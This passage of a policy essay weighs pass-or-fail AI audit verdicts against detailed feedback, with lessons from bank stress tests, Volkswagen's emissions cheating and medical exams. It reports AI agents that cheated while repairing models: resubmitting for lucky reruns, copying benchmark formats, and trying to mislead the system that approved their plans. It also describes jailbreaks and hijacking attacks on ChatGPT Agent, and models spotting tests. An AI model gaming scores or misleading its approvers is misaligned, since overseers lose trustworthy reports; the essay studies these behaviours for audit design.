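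Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one for flattery, 67% for jailbreaks, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model exploits the way it is scored instead of doing what the user wants.

The gains carried over to tests the agents had not optimised for. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Some of these benchmarks were much more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, used a new setting where the model had tools, while the one for power seeking used unseen games from the same collection. In a further audit, an AI system invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns. The repaired models outperformed the originals on almost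 every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Variety in the tests seems to have been essential. When the agents improved their scores on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Each failure had several benchmarks that tested it in different ways. Those for jailbreaks, for instance, used nonsense text, role-play or reworded requests. An auditor that wants a hidden test to encourage real repairs should probably vary its tests in the same way.

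Chen and colleagues did not try giving the agents only pass-or-fail results on the safety tests. The closest comparison is the earlier experiment by Bertran and colleagues, where one-bit answers worked as well as exact scores. But the agents in that experiment could always tell from the answers whether they were moving in the right direction, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show this when the pass mark is far off.

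The agents did receive one pass-or-fail verdict, on whether a repair had damaged the model's general abilities. The evaluator rejected a repair only if the decline on a benchmark was too large to be explained by chance. All ten reported methods passed, yet the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in every case, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. The model repaired for reward hacking also lost 10 points on school mathematics problems. With about 200 items in each of those tests, the evaluator could reliably detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Agents that passed could not tell how much damage they had done. It isn't clear that exact figures would have made them more careful, but a reader who knew only the verdicts would wrongly think that the repairs had done no damage.

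Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. Some methods involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, because of a lucky rerun, and none became a reported method. The agents made little effort to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on high scores might cheat more effectively.

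People who proposed repairs without feedback did worse than the agents. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing methods for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For three of these, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check on general abilities. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas, while each agent team could try about 150 methods and keep the one that scored best, partly by luck. But a developer told only that its model failed is in much the same position as the researchers, and knows even less about what the test measures.

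Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired version scored 65% on the audit that guided the repair, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence about generalisation, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit, but it suggests that weaker models can help repair stronger ones when they get detailed scores.

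### How much does extra detail help?

Experiments on code repair directly compare bare verdicts with fuller feedback. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five language models faulty programs and one of six kinds of feedback. The collection had 3,914 faulty programs from 572 tasks. The simplest kind of feedback was a fixed message that the code was wrong, with a request to correct it.

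| Feedback | Share repaired |
|---|---|
| The code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Warnings from software that inspects code without running it | 49.2% |
| Failed tests, with the expected results | 57.9% |
| Advice from an AI that had not seen the correct program | 48.8% |
| Advice from an AI that had seen the correct program | 62.9% |
| Bare message, warnings, failed tests and the better-informed advice together | 63.6% |

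The bare message did surprisingly well, beating advice from an AI that had to guess at the problem, presumably because wrong advice misdirected the models. An auditor that doesn't know why a model failed may help more by reporting what it observed than by offering a theory. The most useful advice came from an AI that could compare the faulty program with the correct one, but no auditor has a correct version of a frontier model to compare with.

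Even the gain from seeing failed tests may be partly overfitting. Dai and colleagues used the same tests to give feedback and to judge the repaired programs, so a model could have written code to fit the cases it had been shown, as some models did in Gallego's experiments.

The 53% figure probably overstates how much a bare verdict would help an AI developer. The programs were mostly short, and the models could read all the code and a description of what it should do. Nobody can read a frontier model's billions of parameters that way. On the other hand, Dai and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and today's models are much better at finding faults unaided. Repeated feedback also helped, but mostly in the first two or three rounds, so a developer who gets useful reports may not need many audits.

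Research on students suggests a larger benefit from explanations. *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) combined the results of 40 studies. Telling students only whether an answer was right had an average effect of only 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for giving them the correct answer and 0.49 for explaining it. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies and also found that feedback rich in information worked best, with an average effect of 0.99, compared with 0.24 for simple reward or punishment.

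Students are a loose analogy for companies, which have their own laboratories and can investigate a failure for months. But a right-or-wrong mark on each question gives a student far more information than one verdict on a whole exam. If such marks barely help students learn, a developer is unlikely to learn much just from a single verdict on 1,000 items.

### Flaws that developers repaired after detailed reports

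The clearest examples of detailed reports leading to quick repairs come from government evaluators. In 2025, the US testing body CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks on a computer, by combining ordinary software weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack got past several layers of protection and worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

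With only a verdict, OpenAI would have had to find the same combination of weaknesses for itself.

VentureBeat reported that before ChatGPT Agent launched, 16 outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biological safety submitted 110 attempted attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI's engineers used the individual findings to write fixes before the launch. A single verdict on the whole exercise would have remained "fail" even after the engineers had fixed 15 of the 16 problems.

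Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The two bodies tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. The institute says part of its job is to work closely with developers to find and fix weaknesses. In 2026 it gave OpenAI similarly specific information about the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 described earlier.

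Companies choose which of these examples to publish, and they are less likely to publicize a slow or failed repair. A quick repair may also stop only the reported attack and leave similar ones working. Most of the examples involve software and filters around a model, which engineers can change in hours, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a developer could correct a tendency to deceive that is spread through the model itself.

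Still, they support a broader argument for detailed reports. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that AI lags far behind software security in how outsiders report flaws. They propose standard flaw reports that would make problems easier to submit, reproduce and rank by urgency. They also want developers to set up disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and they want a system for passing reports on to everyone affected. Jailbreaks that work on one company's model often work on others', so if an auditor sends one developer only a bare verdict, its competitors also miss a warning.

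This argument is strongest for auditors that search for flaws rather than measure how common they are. An auditor that reveals a jailbreak loses one attack, but it can search for another after the repair and see whether the developer fixed more than the reported case. An auditor that samples 1,000 requests to estimate a failure rate loses more, because it can't reuse the requests once it has revealed them.

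### What the developer can find and what only the auditor knows

Developers can inspect training data, examine a model's internal activity and run millions of tests without using up any of the auditor's hidden items. They can also use some of the auditor's tools. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the agent's own flaws, and OpenAI could have done the same on a much larger scale.

Such tools help most before an audit. In the example with 32 equally likely faults, suppose the developer's own tests can detect 24. A sensible developer runs these tests first and repairs whatever they find. If its model then fails the audit, the fault must be one of the eight that the tests can't detect. The developer would need 3 more bits to identify the fault, or up to seven audits if it tried the repairs one at a time.

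The developer's tests have shortened the list of possible faults, but they can't help it choose among those that remain. This is true of any careful developer, since the faults that reach the auditor are the ones its own tests missed. In this example, a bare verdict is more useful to a careless developer that skipped its own tests, because it could respond to a "fail" by running them and would find the fault three times out of four.

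A careful developer can still learn from a "fail" that its tests missed something, and can write new ones. Automated researchers might eventually make this easy. But Chen and colleagues point out that their method needs a benchmark, and that new or rare failures often have none. If the auditor has invented the first good test for a problem, the developer may have no way to measure its progress.

Sometimes the auditor has expert knowledge that the developer cannot easily acquire. Anthropic described its work on safeguards against nuclear misuse with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Energy's laboratories as combining the government's expertise in the subject with the company's technical abilities. In this field, a developer that receives only a verdict might read every answer its model gave and still not know which ones would help someone build a weapon,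 because much of the knowledge needed to judge them is secret. The auditor could write a separate practice set for the developer, but someone with access to that knowledge would first have to check that the practice items revealed nothing dangerous.

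## What happened when other inspectors withheld or disclosed their tests?

Inspectors in banking, car emissions and medicine have made different choices about which parts of their tests to hide. The US Federal Reserve kept its models for testing banks mostly secret for years, later began publishing them, and decided in 2026 to continue. Regulators published every second of the laboratory test for car exhaust, and Volkswagen wrote software that recognised it. The US medical licensing exam stopped reporting scores for one of its parts, and candidates competed on the next part instead.

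| Test | Method | Particular questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank stress test, before the change | Mostly secret | Published before the calculation | Detailed figures for each bank |
| Laboratory emissions test | Public | Public | Measured emissions |
| Medical exam Step 1, since 2022 | Subjects and pass mark public | Secret | Pass or fail |

### Bank stress tests: secret models, public results

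Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calculates how a hypothetical severe recession would affect large banks. It uses 21 models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. The result helps determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 9% at its lowest, the bank needs a buffer of 3%, plus an allowance for a year of planned dividends. Every fraction of a point costs money, so banks care about the exact figure as well as about passing.

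The Federal Reserve has long published the imagined recession for its bank stress tests in advance and the results afterwards, but it kept the calculation in between secret. Before 2019 it described its models only in an appendix to the results. It then began to publish their structure, their key variables and the losses some of them predicted for made-up loan portfolios, but a bank still couldn't work out its own result. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, defended the secrecy in 2016, arguing that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". He expected that banks would then take risks in areas the models measured badly.

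The banks complained that even careful preparation could end in an unexpected and costly failure. Leitner and Williams (2020) built a mathematical model of this dispute in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In the model, a bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but that asset is better for society only if it would be worth enough in a crisis. A bank that buys the safe asset always passes, while one that buys the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. A bank that fails has to give up the asset and pay a penalty.

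Suppose society wants the bank to buy only if the asset would keep at least 50 cents of each dollar in a crisis. The pass mark is also 50 cents, and the regulator's estimates have a typical error of 10 cents. If the regulator reveals its estimate, a bank whose asset would really keep only 40 cents will buy whenever the estimate is above 50, which happens about 16% of the time. This is the simplest form of gaming, because the bank buys an asset it knows is bad, knowing it will pass.

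If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the bank has to weigh the odds. It will buy if

chance of passing > penalty / (penalty + gain).

A bank that gains $1 million by passing and loses $4 million by failing will buy an asset only if the chance of passing is at least 80%. With these errors, that means assets worth at least 58 cents. The bank no longer buys the 40-cent asset, but it also turns down good assets worth between 50 and 58 cents. Leitner and Williams cite evidence that real banks behave this way, from a study in which uncertainty about mortgage rules led banks to lend less.

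The regulator can correct the excess caution by making the test easier. With a pass mark of about 42 cents, the same bank buys exactly the assets worth 50 cents or more. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure.

Partial disclosure can be better still when the bank is eager to take risks. Suppose the gain is $4 million and the penalty $1 million, so a 20% chance of passing is enough for the bank to take the risk. The regulator would need a pass mark of about 58 cents to keep this bank away from assets worth less than 50 cents, and an asset worth 60 cents would then fail 44% of the time. The regulator may do better to tell the bank in advance only whether its estimate is above or below some cutoff. Hearing "below" makes even an eager bank more cautious. Leitner and Williams (2023) add in the published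 version that some disclosure may also be best when capital shortfalls do little harm.

Secrecy is harder to justify when one pass mark must apply to very different banks. With a pass mark of 42 cents, the cautious bank in the example behaves perfectly, but the keen one will buy assets worth as little as 33 cents. Leitner and Williams show that full transparency is better than secrecy if the banks differ enough. Secrecy also requires the regulator to keep its promises about what it will reveal and which banks it will fail.

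Whether the regulator should publish the results of its stress tests is a separate question from whether it should disclose its models. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, found that publishing results can stop banks from sharing risks, because nobody wants to insure a bank known to be weak. But they also found that in some cases banks won't share risks unless the regulator discloses something. The Federal Reserve could therefore have good reasons to hide its models and publish its results, or to do the reverse.

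### Why the Federal Reserve changed course

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would open its models to public comment, and banking groups sued it the same month. In a statement carried by Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the plaintiffs said that keeping the models secret broke the law on how agencies make rules, made capital requirements swing for no good reason and raised the cost of credit. The last two claims come from an interested party, but Leitner and Williams's work would lead one to expect both effects.

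The proposals followed on 24 October 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The Federal Reserve published its models' equations, variables and coefficients on its website, with the reasons for each choice and the alternatives it had considered. It offered to publish them every year and to answer comments before making any material change.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) sets out the arguments for and against disclosing the models. The arguments for disclosure are that banks could plan better and might lend more if they could predict their requirements, academics and analysts could find mistakes, investors could judge banks' risks better, and everyone could see that supervisors had not adjusted a model to get the result they wanted.

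The Federal Reserve itself lists serious drawbacks of disclosure. Banks could arrange their assets to minimise their capital requirements, so risks might build up wherever the models are lenient. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and copy the official ones, which the document calls "model monoculture", and all the large banks would then miss the same dangers. Leitner and Williams had noted a similar problem with the 2019 reform, which showed how the models treat a few sample portfolios and so could steer banks towards the same assets.

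Public comment also slows changes to the models. The Federal Reserve gave the example of an outdated test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the US government had to take over in 2008.

The Federal Reserve concluded that the benefits justified the costs, but it did not quantify either. It also added protections that don't depend on secret models. The test would use each bank's balance sheet from 30 September instead of 31 December, so that banks could not rearrange their assets after seeing the proposed recession scenario. The data would therefore be three months older. For banks with large trading businesses, the test also includes a sudden market shock on a date that the Federal Reserve picks. That date had always fallen within the same five months, but under the proposal it could fall at any point in a full year. This makes it harder for a bank to look safe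 just for the test. The trade press was already describing this practice, known as window dressing, in 2019, when the models were still mostly secret.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the plan. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), he had warned in September 2025 that public comment on the models could encourage gaming, and he wanted to stop using the test to set each bank's capital buffer. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of the comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), Barr called this the stagnation he had predicted. The Federal Reserve ran the test later that year on largely unchanged models.

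Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. 鲍 writes in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Barr dissented and that the final rules are close to the proposals. Large trading banks will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects year-to-year swings in the requirements to fall by about half, with no material change in their overall level.

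Nobody can yet tell whether banks will game the published models, because the Federal Reserve hasn't yet used them to set a buffer. The Federal Reserve gave up secrecy under legal pressure and because it valued predictability and accountability more, so the reversal isn't evidence that secrecy failed to prevent gaming.

### Emissions: a test that everyone could see

Until 2017, European regulators approved new cars with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A driver put the car on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew the whole pattern, the permitted temperatures and the limits. American regulators used a different cycle that was just as public.

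*How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) analyzed Volkswagen's test-detecting software and found that it compared the distance the car had covered since starting with the distances expected in known test cycles. As long as the distance matched a test cycle, the car kept its exhaust cleaning fully active. On the road, the distance soon stopped matching, and the car switched to a mode that polluted more.

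Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, so the standard was achievable. The results came out in 2014, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

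Volkswagen's first response shows that detailed findings do not always lead to honest repairs. In its 2017 guilty plea in the US, the company admitted that its engineers had made the software better at recognising tests by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning. They installed this change in cars already on the road while telling customers and regulators that the update would reduce emissions.

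Outright fraud explains only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. In 2016 the British government tested 37 popular diesel models and found no other manufacturer using Volkswagen's device. But cars built to the newest standard, which limited nitrogen oxides to 80 milligrams per kilometre, averaged about 500 milligrams on the road. Many cleaned their exhaust less in cool weather than in the laboratory, which was always warm. The manufacturers said this was needed to protect the engine.

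The same thing happened more slowly with carbon dioxide. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, compared official figures with drivers' fuel records. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and 39% above it for cars sold in 2017. Manufacturers had learned to prepare cars for the test cycle and to favour technologies that did well in it.

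In September 2017, Europe began adding a road test for nitrogen oxides, done on public roads with portable equipment. The rules specify a range of speeds, temperatures and hills instead of an exact route, so software can't recognize the test from a single pattern. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times. Diesel cars approved under these rules have been much cleaner in road measurements than their predecessors.

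For carbon dioxide, Europe only replaced the old laboratory cycle with a longer, more realistic one, which was also public. The same research group found that in German data the gap fell to about 8% for cars sold in 2018, but had grown back to about 14% by 2022. Fuel meters built into cars have shown a larger gap, roughly 20% for cars registered in 2021. The new test narrowed the gap a great deal at first, but then manufacturers began adapting to it.

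None of these tests hid the score. A car maker that measured its own emissions before the official test already knew what result to expect, so it would have made no difference if the regulator had reported only "pass". The new road test works better, even though its rules are public, because the conditions vary and resemble real driving.

### When vagueness about rewards reduces gaming

Regulators could also have kept manufacturers uncertain about what would count. The economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied this option in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, where an employer needs a worker to do two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier for him. If he knows exactly how each task affects his pay, he will put too much effort into the easier one.

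Suppose the worker has ten hours and produces 1.2 units an hour on the first task and 1 unit an hour on the second. If his pay is the average output of the two tasks, he earns 6 by spending all his time on the first and 5.5 by splitting it equally, so he neglects the second.

Suppose the employer will pay for the output of only one task, chosen by a coin toss after the work is done. A worker who did only the first task gets 12 or nothing, an average of 6. A worker who divided his time gets 6 or 5, an average of 5.5. A worker who dislikes risk enough will accept the slightly lower average and do both tasks.

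The worker still bears some risk because his pay depends partly on chance, however conscientious he is, and he may demand higher pay in return. Ederer and colleagues find that opaque schemes produce more balanced effort but impose more risk for each unit of effort. These schemes are most likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, the worker only weakly prefers one task to the other, he strongly dislikes risk, and performance can be measured precisely.

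The worker in the example knows both possible rules and the odds, but not which rule will apply. This kind of vagueness is compatible with publishing the list of what might count. It has little effect on a worker who is indifferent to risk, since he will still gamble on the first task.

A supervisor who can check only a few of a worker's actions does better to announce which ones if workers respond little to penalties, according to a result by the economist Edward Lazear that Leitner and Williams mention. Without the announcement, workers face only a small chance of a small penalty, which deters nobody. An auditor with little power over developers might likewise achieve more by naming a few subjects and testing them thoroughly.

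### Step 1: the score disappears

Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination covers basic science, and medical students usually take it before most of their hospital training. It was designed to help decide who may practise medicine. But it reported a three-digit score, which hospitals used to decide whom to interview for specialist training. Students who already knew enough to pass spent months trying to raise their scores.

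On 26 January 2022 the exam's organisers stopped reporting scores, so candidates and hospitals now learn only whether a candidate passed. The questions are still secret, while the subjects and the pass mark are public.

The first-attempt pass rate for students at American and Canadian schools awarding the MD degree fell from 96% in 2021 to 93% in 2022 and 92% in 2023. For students from schools abroad, it fell from 82% to 74% and then 72%. The organisers also raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 on the day of the change. American scores had averaged about 230 with a standard deviation of about 19, so the higher mark should have failed less than one extra student in a hundred, which leaves most of the fall unexplained.

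The most likely explanation is that students aimed lower once extra points stopped counting. A bad day is more likely to make a student fail if they were aiming for 205 rather than 240. The pandemic had also disrupted teaching, and the two effects can't be separated using these figures. If students did study less for Step 1, the reform achieved part of its purpose, but more of them failed as a result.

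Hospitals still had to choose among thousands of applicants, so they turned to Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, a later exam that still has a three-digit score. Makhoul and colleagues surveyed training directors in 2020, soon after the organisers announced the change, and most expected to do this. Step 2 tests patient care, so it may be a better exam to study for. But students now have one fewer chance to show a high score, and Step 2 comes shortly before they apply.

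Withholding the score did not keep the questions secret. In January 2024 the organisers invalidated the results of more than 800 candidates linked to Nepal because unusual patterns in their answers suggested they had seen exam questions beforehand. The organisers could still analyse the answers because they had withheld the detail only from candidates and hospitals.

They also give failing candidates more than one bit of information. These candidates learn roughly how far below the pass mark they scored and which subjects they were weak in, so they can prepare better for the next attempt. Candidates get at most four attempts at each Step, and failures stay on the record that hospitals see.

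### What carries over to AI audits

Hiding a test's method has a different effect from hiding its score. A bank that doesn't know the Federal Reserve's models has to be careful about all its risks before the test. A medical student who won't receive a score still knows what to prepare for, and loses only the reward afterward for doing better than a pass. An AI auditor that hides its criteria resembles the old stress test, while one that publishes its criteria and reports only the verdict resembles Step 1. The Federal Reserve's reversal is an argument against hiding the criteria, but it has little bearing on single-bit reporting because banks received detailed results both before and after it.

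Developers may be too cautious under either policy, but secret criteria make the problem worse. A developer that can't tell how an auditor will judge chemistry questions may train its model to refuse most of them, including a student's homework, just as a cautious bank turns down sound loans. Leitner and Williams propose making the test easier, but this works badly when one pass mark covers very different companies. A developer with a billion users waiting for a release has much more to lose from failing than a small laboratory does.

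The Federal Reserve's use of dates would work well in AI audits. An auditor could require the developer to hand over a fixed version of the model before the auditor announces the specific scenarios, as a bank's balance sheet is now fixed before the Federal Reserve publishes its recession scenario. The auditor could then explain the test openly without helping that version pass, though the explanation would still help the next version.

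Road testing transfers less easily to AI. The West Virginia researchers could rent a car and drive it anywhere without asking Volkswagen. Outsiders can similarly test a public AI model, but not one that a company uses only internally or has not yet released. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that every audit system it examined gave auditors some way to see confidential information, in sharp contrast to AI. A language model can also detect far subtler signs of a test than a motionless steering wheel, so varied and realistic test conditions are harder to create.

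Step 1 is the closest precedent for a bare verdict, but an AI developer, unlike a student, can make a thousand slightly different copies of a candidate and submit the one that passes. The exam's limit on attempts and its permanent record of failures would therefore matter more in an AI audit than in medicine. As with the move to Step 2, if auditors stop publishing scores, customers and investors who want to rank models will rely on whatever scores are left, and developers will optimise for those.

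The three regulators could also enforce their decisions. The Federal Reserve can make a bank hold more capital, a car can't be sold without approval, and a student who never passes Step 1 can't become a doctor by that route. Raji and colleagues warn that an audited AI company can ignore its results or use them selectively. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing lawsuits over how it had collected photos of faces. A bare "pass" would be even easier to advertise this way, because it wouldn't show customers how little the auditor had tested.

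## What reasons is a failed developer owed, and who checks the auditor?

A developer that fails an audit needs to know why before it can show that the auditor made a mistake. Public authorities in the EU and the US usually have to give reasons when they block a product, but few laws require the same of private auditors. A regulator or a second auditor could check a verdict without showing the developer the details, though it might miss mistakes that only the developer would recognise.

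### When the auditor is wrong

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit wrongly listed 12 harmless chemistry questions as dangerous. A good model answers them and loses 12 marks, so a model that deserved 955 out of 1,000 gets 943 and fails. Anyone with a chemistry degree could point out the mistake after seeing the questions, but a developer that is told only "fail" doesn't know they exist.

The auditor's software can also go wrong, for example by cutting off long answers and marking them as failures. Or the auditor may have set the pass mark at 950 for no good reason. A developer can dispute a published pass mark before the audit starts, but not a faulty test item or software fault it doesn't know about. These mistakes are likely to be common. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it "notoriously difficult"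 to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want.

A developer that has logged the auditor's prompts could use them to find a mistake in the audit and contest the verdict. Letting developers see the prompts spoils a hidden test set, but an auditor that hides them should offer another way to appeal.

An auditor can also fail good models without making any mistake in the items. Suppose an audit has ten criteria and a model must meet all of them. A sound model meets each one 90% of the time, because some samples of items happen to be harder than others. If the ten results are independent, the chance of meeting them all is

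0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

The audit therefore fails 65% of sound models. If each model either passed every criterion or failed every one, the audit would fail only 10%, and the rate for real audits is presumably somewhere in between. For a sound model to have a 90% chance of passing ten independent criteria, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

If half the models submitted are sound, and the unsound ones always fail, about 39% of the models that fail are sound. Their developers could not tell from the verdict that the models were sound. A list of the failed criteria would help a lot, because about 60% of the sound models that fail miss only one criterion. The developer could then ask the auditor to repeat that part of the test before spending months on a repair.

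### How a developer could object

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) proposes a procedure for disputes. At fixed points in the audit, a company could correct factual errors in the draft findings, supply evidence the auditor had missed, and respond to the preliminary conclusions before the auditor makes them final. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator could decide. Arbitrators could also settle disputes over how much the auditor may see and what the company may redact from the published version.

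These opportunities also give a company a chance to pressure the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want to control them carefully. The auditor would note the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers could see how the auditor had dealt with them. Disputes should not hold up the whole audit for long. The auditor would keep the right to choose its methods and decide what counts as failure. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, which would stop either side from changing the pass mark afterwards.

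Most of this procedure works only if the developer can read draft findings. A developer that gets a single-bit report could still check that the auditor had tested the right version of the model with the right settings, because those details reveal nothing about the test items. It could also object to the pass mark. But it could not correct the auditor's mistake about the 12 chemistry questions, and an arbitrator would have to find that mistake without the developer's help.

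### Reasons that public authorities must give

In the EU, a 2019 regulation on market surveillance requires national authorities to state the exact grounds for any order that restricts a product and to tell the company how it can challenge the order. Except in urgent cases, they must give the company at least ten working days to present its side before they issue the order. The EU's AI Act extends these rights to developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission can ask such a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

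The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. It gives people access to their own files, with an exception for legitimate confidentiality. The Commission could probably use that exception to keep test items secret, but it would still have to explain what was wrong with the model.

The AI Act even requires some private testers to give reasons. Before selling certain high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, a company may need a certificate from an independent testing organisation, which the Act calls a notified body. A notified body that restricts or withdraws a certificate must give reasons, and the company can appeal. If the body refuses a certificate because of poor training data, it must explain what is wrong with the data. These rules don't cover tests of frontier models, but they show that EU legislators expected a private tester to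 explain a fail.

The main American rules on giving reasons come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which normally requires a federal agency that turns down a written application to include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". In *Butte County v. Hogen* (2010), a federal appeals court held that this statement must contain reasoning, not just a conclusion. An agency that rejected a model and wrote only "the model failed our audit" would therefore have a weak case in court, and if a private auditor had sent it only the verdict, the agency would have no reasons to add.

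A company that already has a licence gets more protection. According to the Act's official text on govinfo, an agency must give the holder written notice of the relevant facts and a chance to comply before it withdraws a licence. It can skip both steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The Act also exempts decisions that rest solely on an inspection or a test from the formal hearing it would otherwise require. Congress evidently thought that a hearing adds little when anyone can repeat the measurement, but a developer can't repeat a hidden test.

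Some agencies have to go further. When the US Food and Drug Administration declines to approve a new drug, its rules require it to describe the specific deficiencies it found and, where possible, to recommend how the company should address them. Drug companies can't easily overfit to this advice, because they have to run new trials on patients.

### What the new audit rules require

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no suitable evaluator can be found. The developer must include any available reports from these evaluators in the model report it sends to the Commission's AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The code doesn't say how much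 the evaluator must tell the developer, so an evaluator could give only a pass-or-fail verdict. The AI Office might then also receive only that verdict, because the reports reach it through the developer.

Illinois has gone furthest in the US. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance "(or lack thereof)" and make recommendations.

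According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days, and the state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the agency as the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

An auditor in Illinois couldn't meet these requirements by reporting only a pass or fail. But the law concerns whether the developer follows its own safety framework, which the auditor judges mostly from documents and interviews. The auditor could report on all of that in detail without revealing the items of a hidden test.

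Other states have so far left the contents of audit reports to be decided later. California's legislature approved SB 813 in August, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). Under an earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, a new commission would have written the standards for auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, says the enacted version gives that job to working groups convened by an existing state agency. A companion measure, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling AI audits in California without registering. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

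California's legislators also proposed child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The auditor would have to send its report to the state's Attorney General, according to a June tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026). This would avoid the weakness in the EU code, because the Attorney General would not depend on the developer to pass on the report.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government, not an auditor, issued the most dramatic "fail" so far. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

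The department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China but didn't identify any such use of the models. Gizmodo pointed out that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity.

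Anthropic understood the real problem to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, but at first the government gave it only verbal evidence. A company that had only the letter might have tightened its checks on foreign customers, which would have done nothing about a jailbreak.

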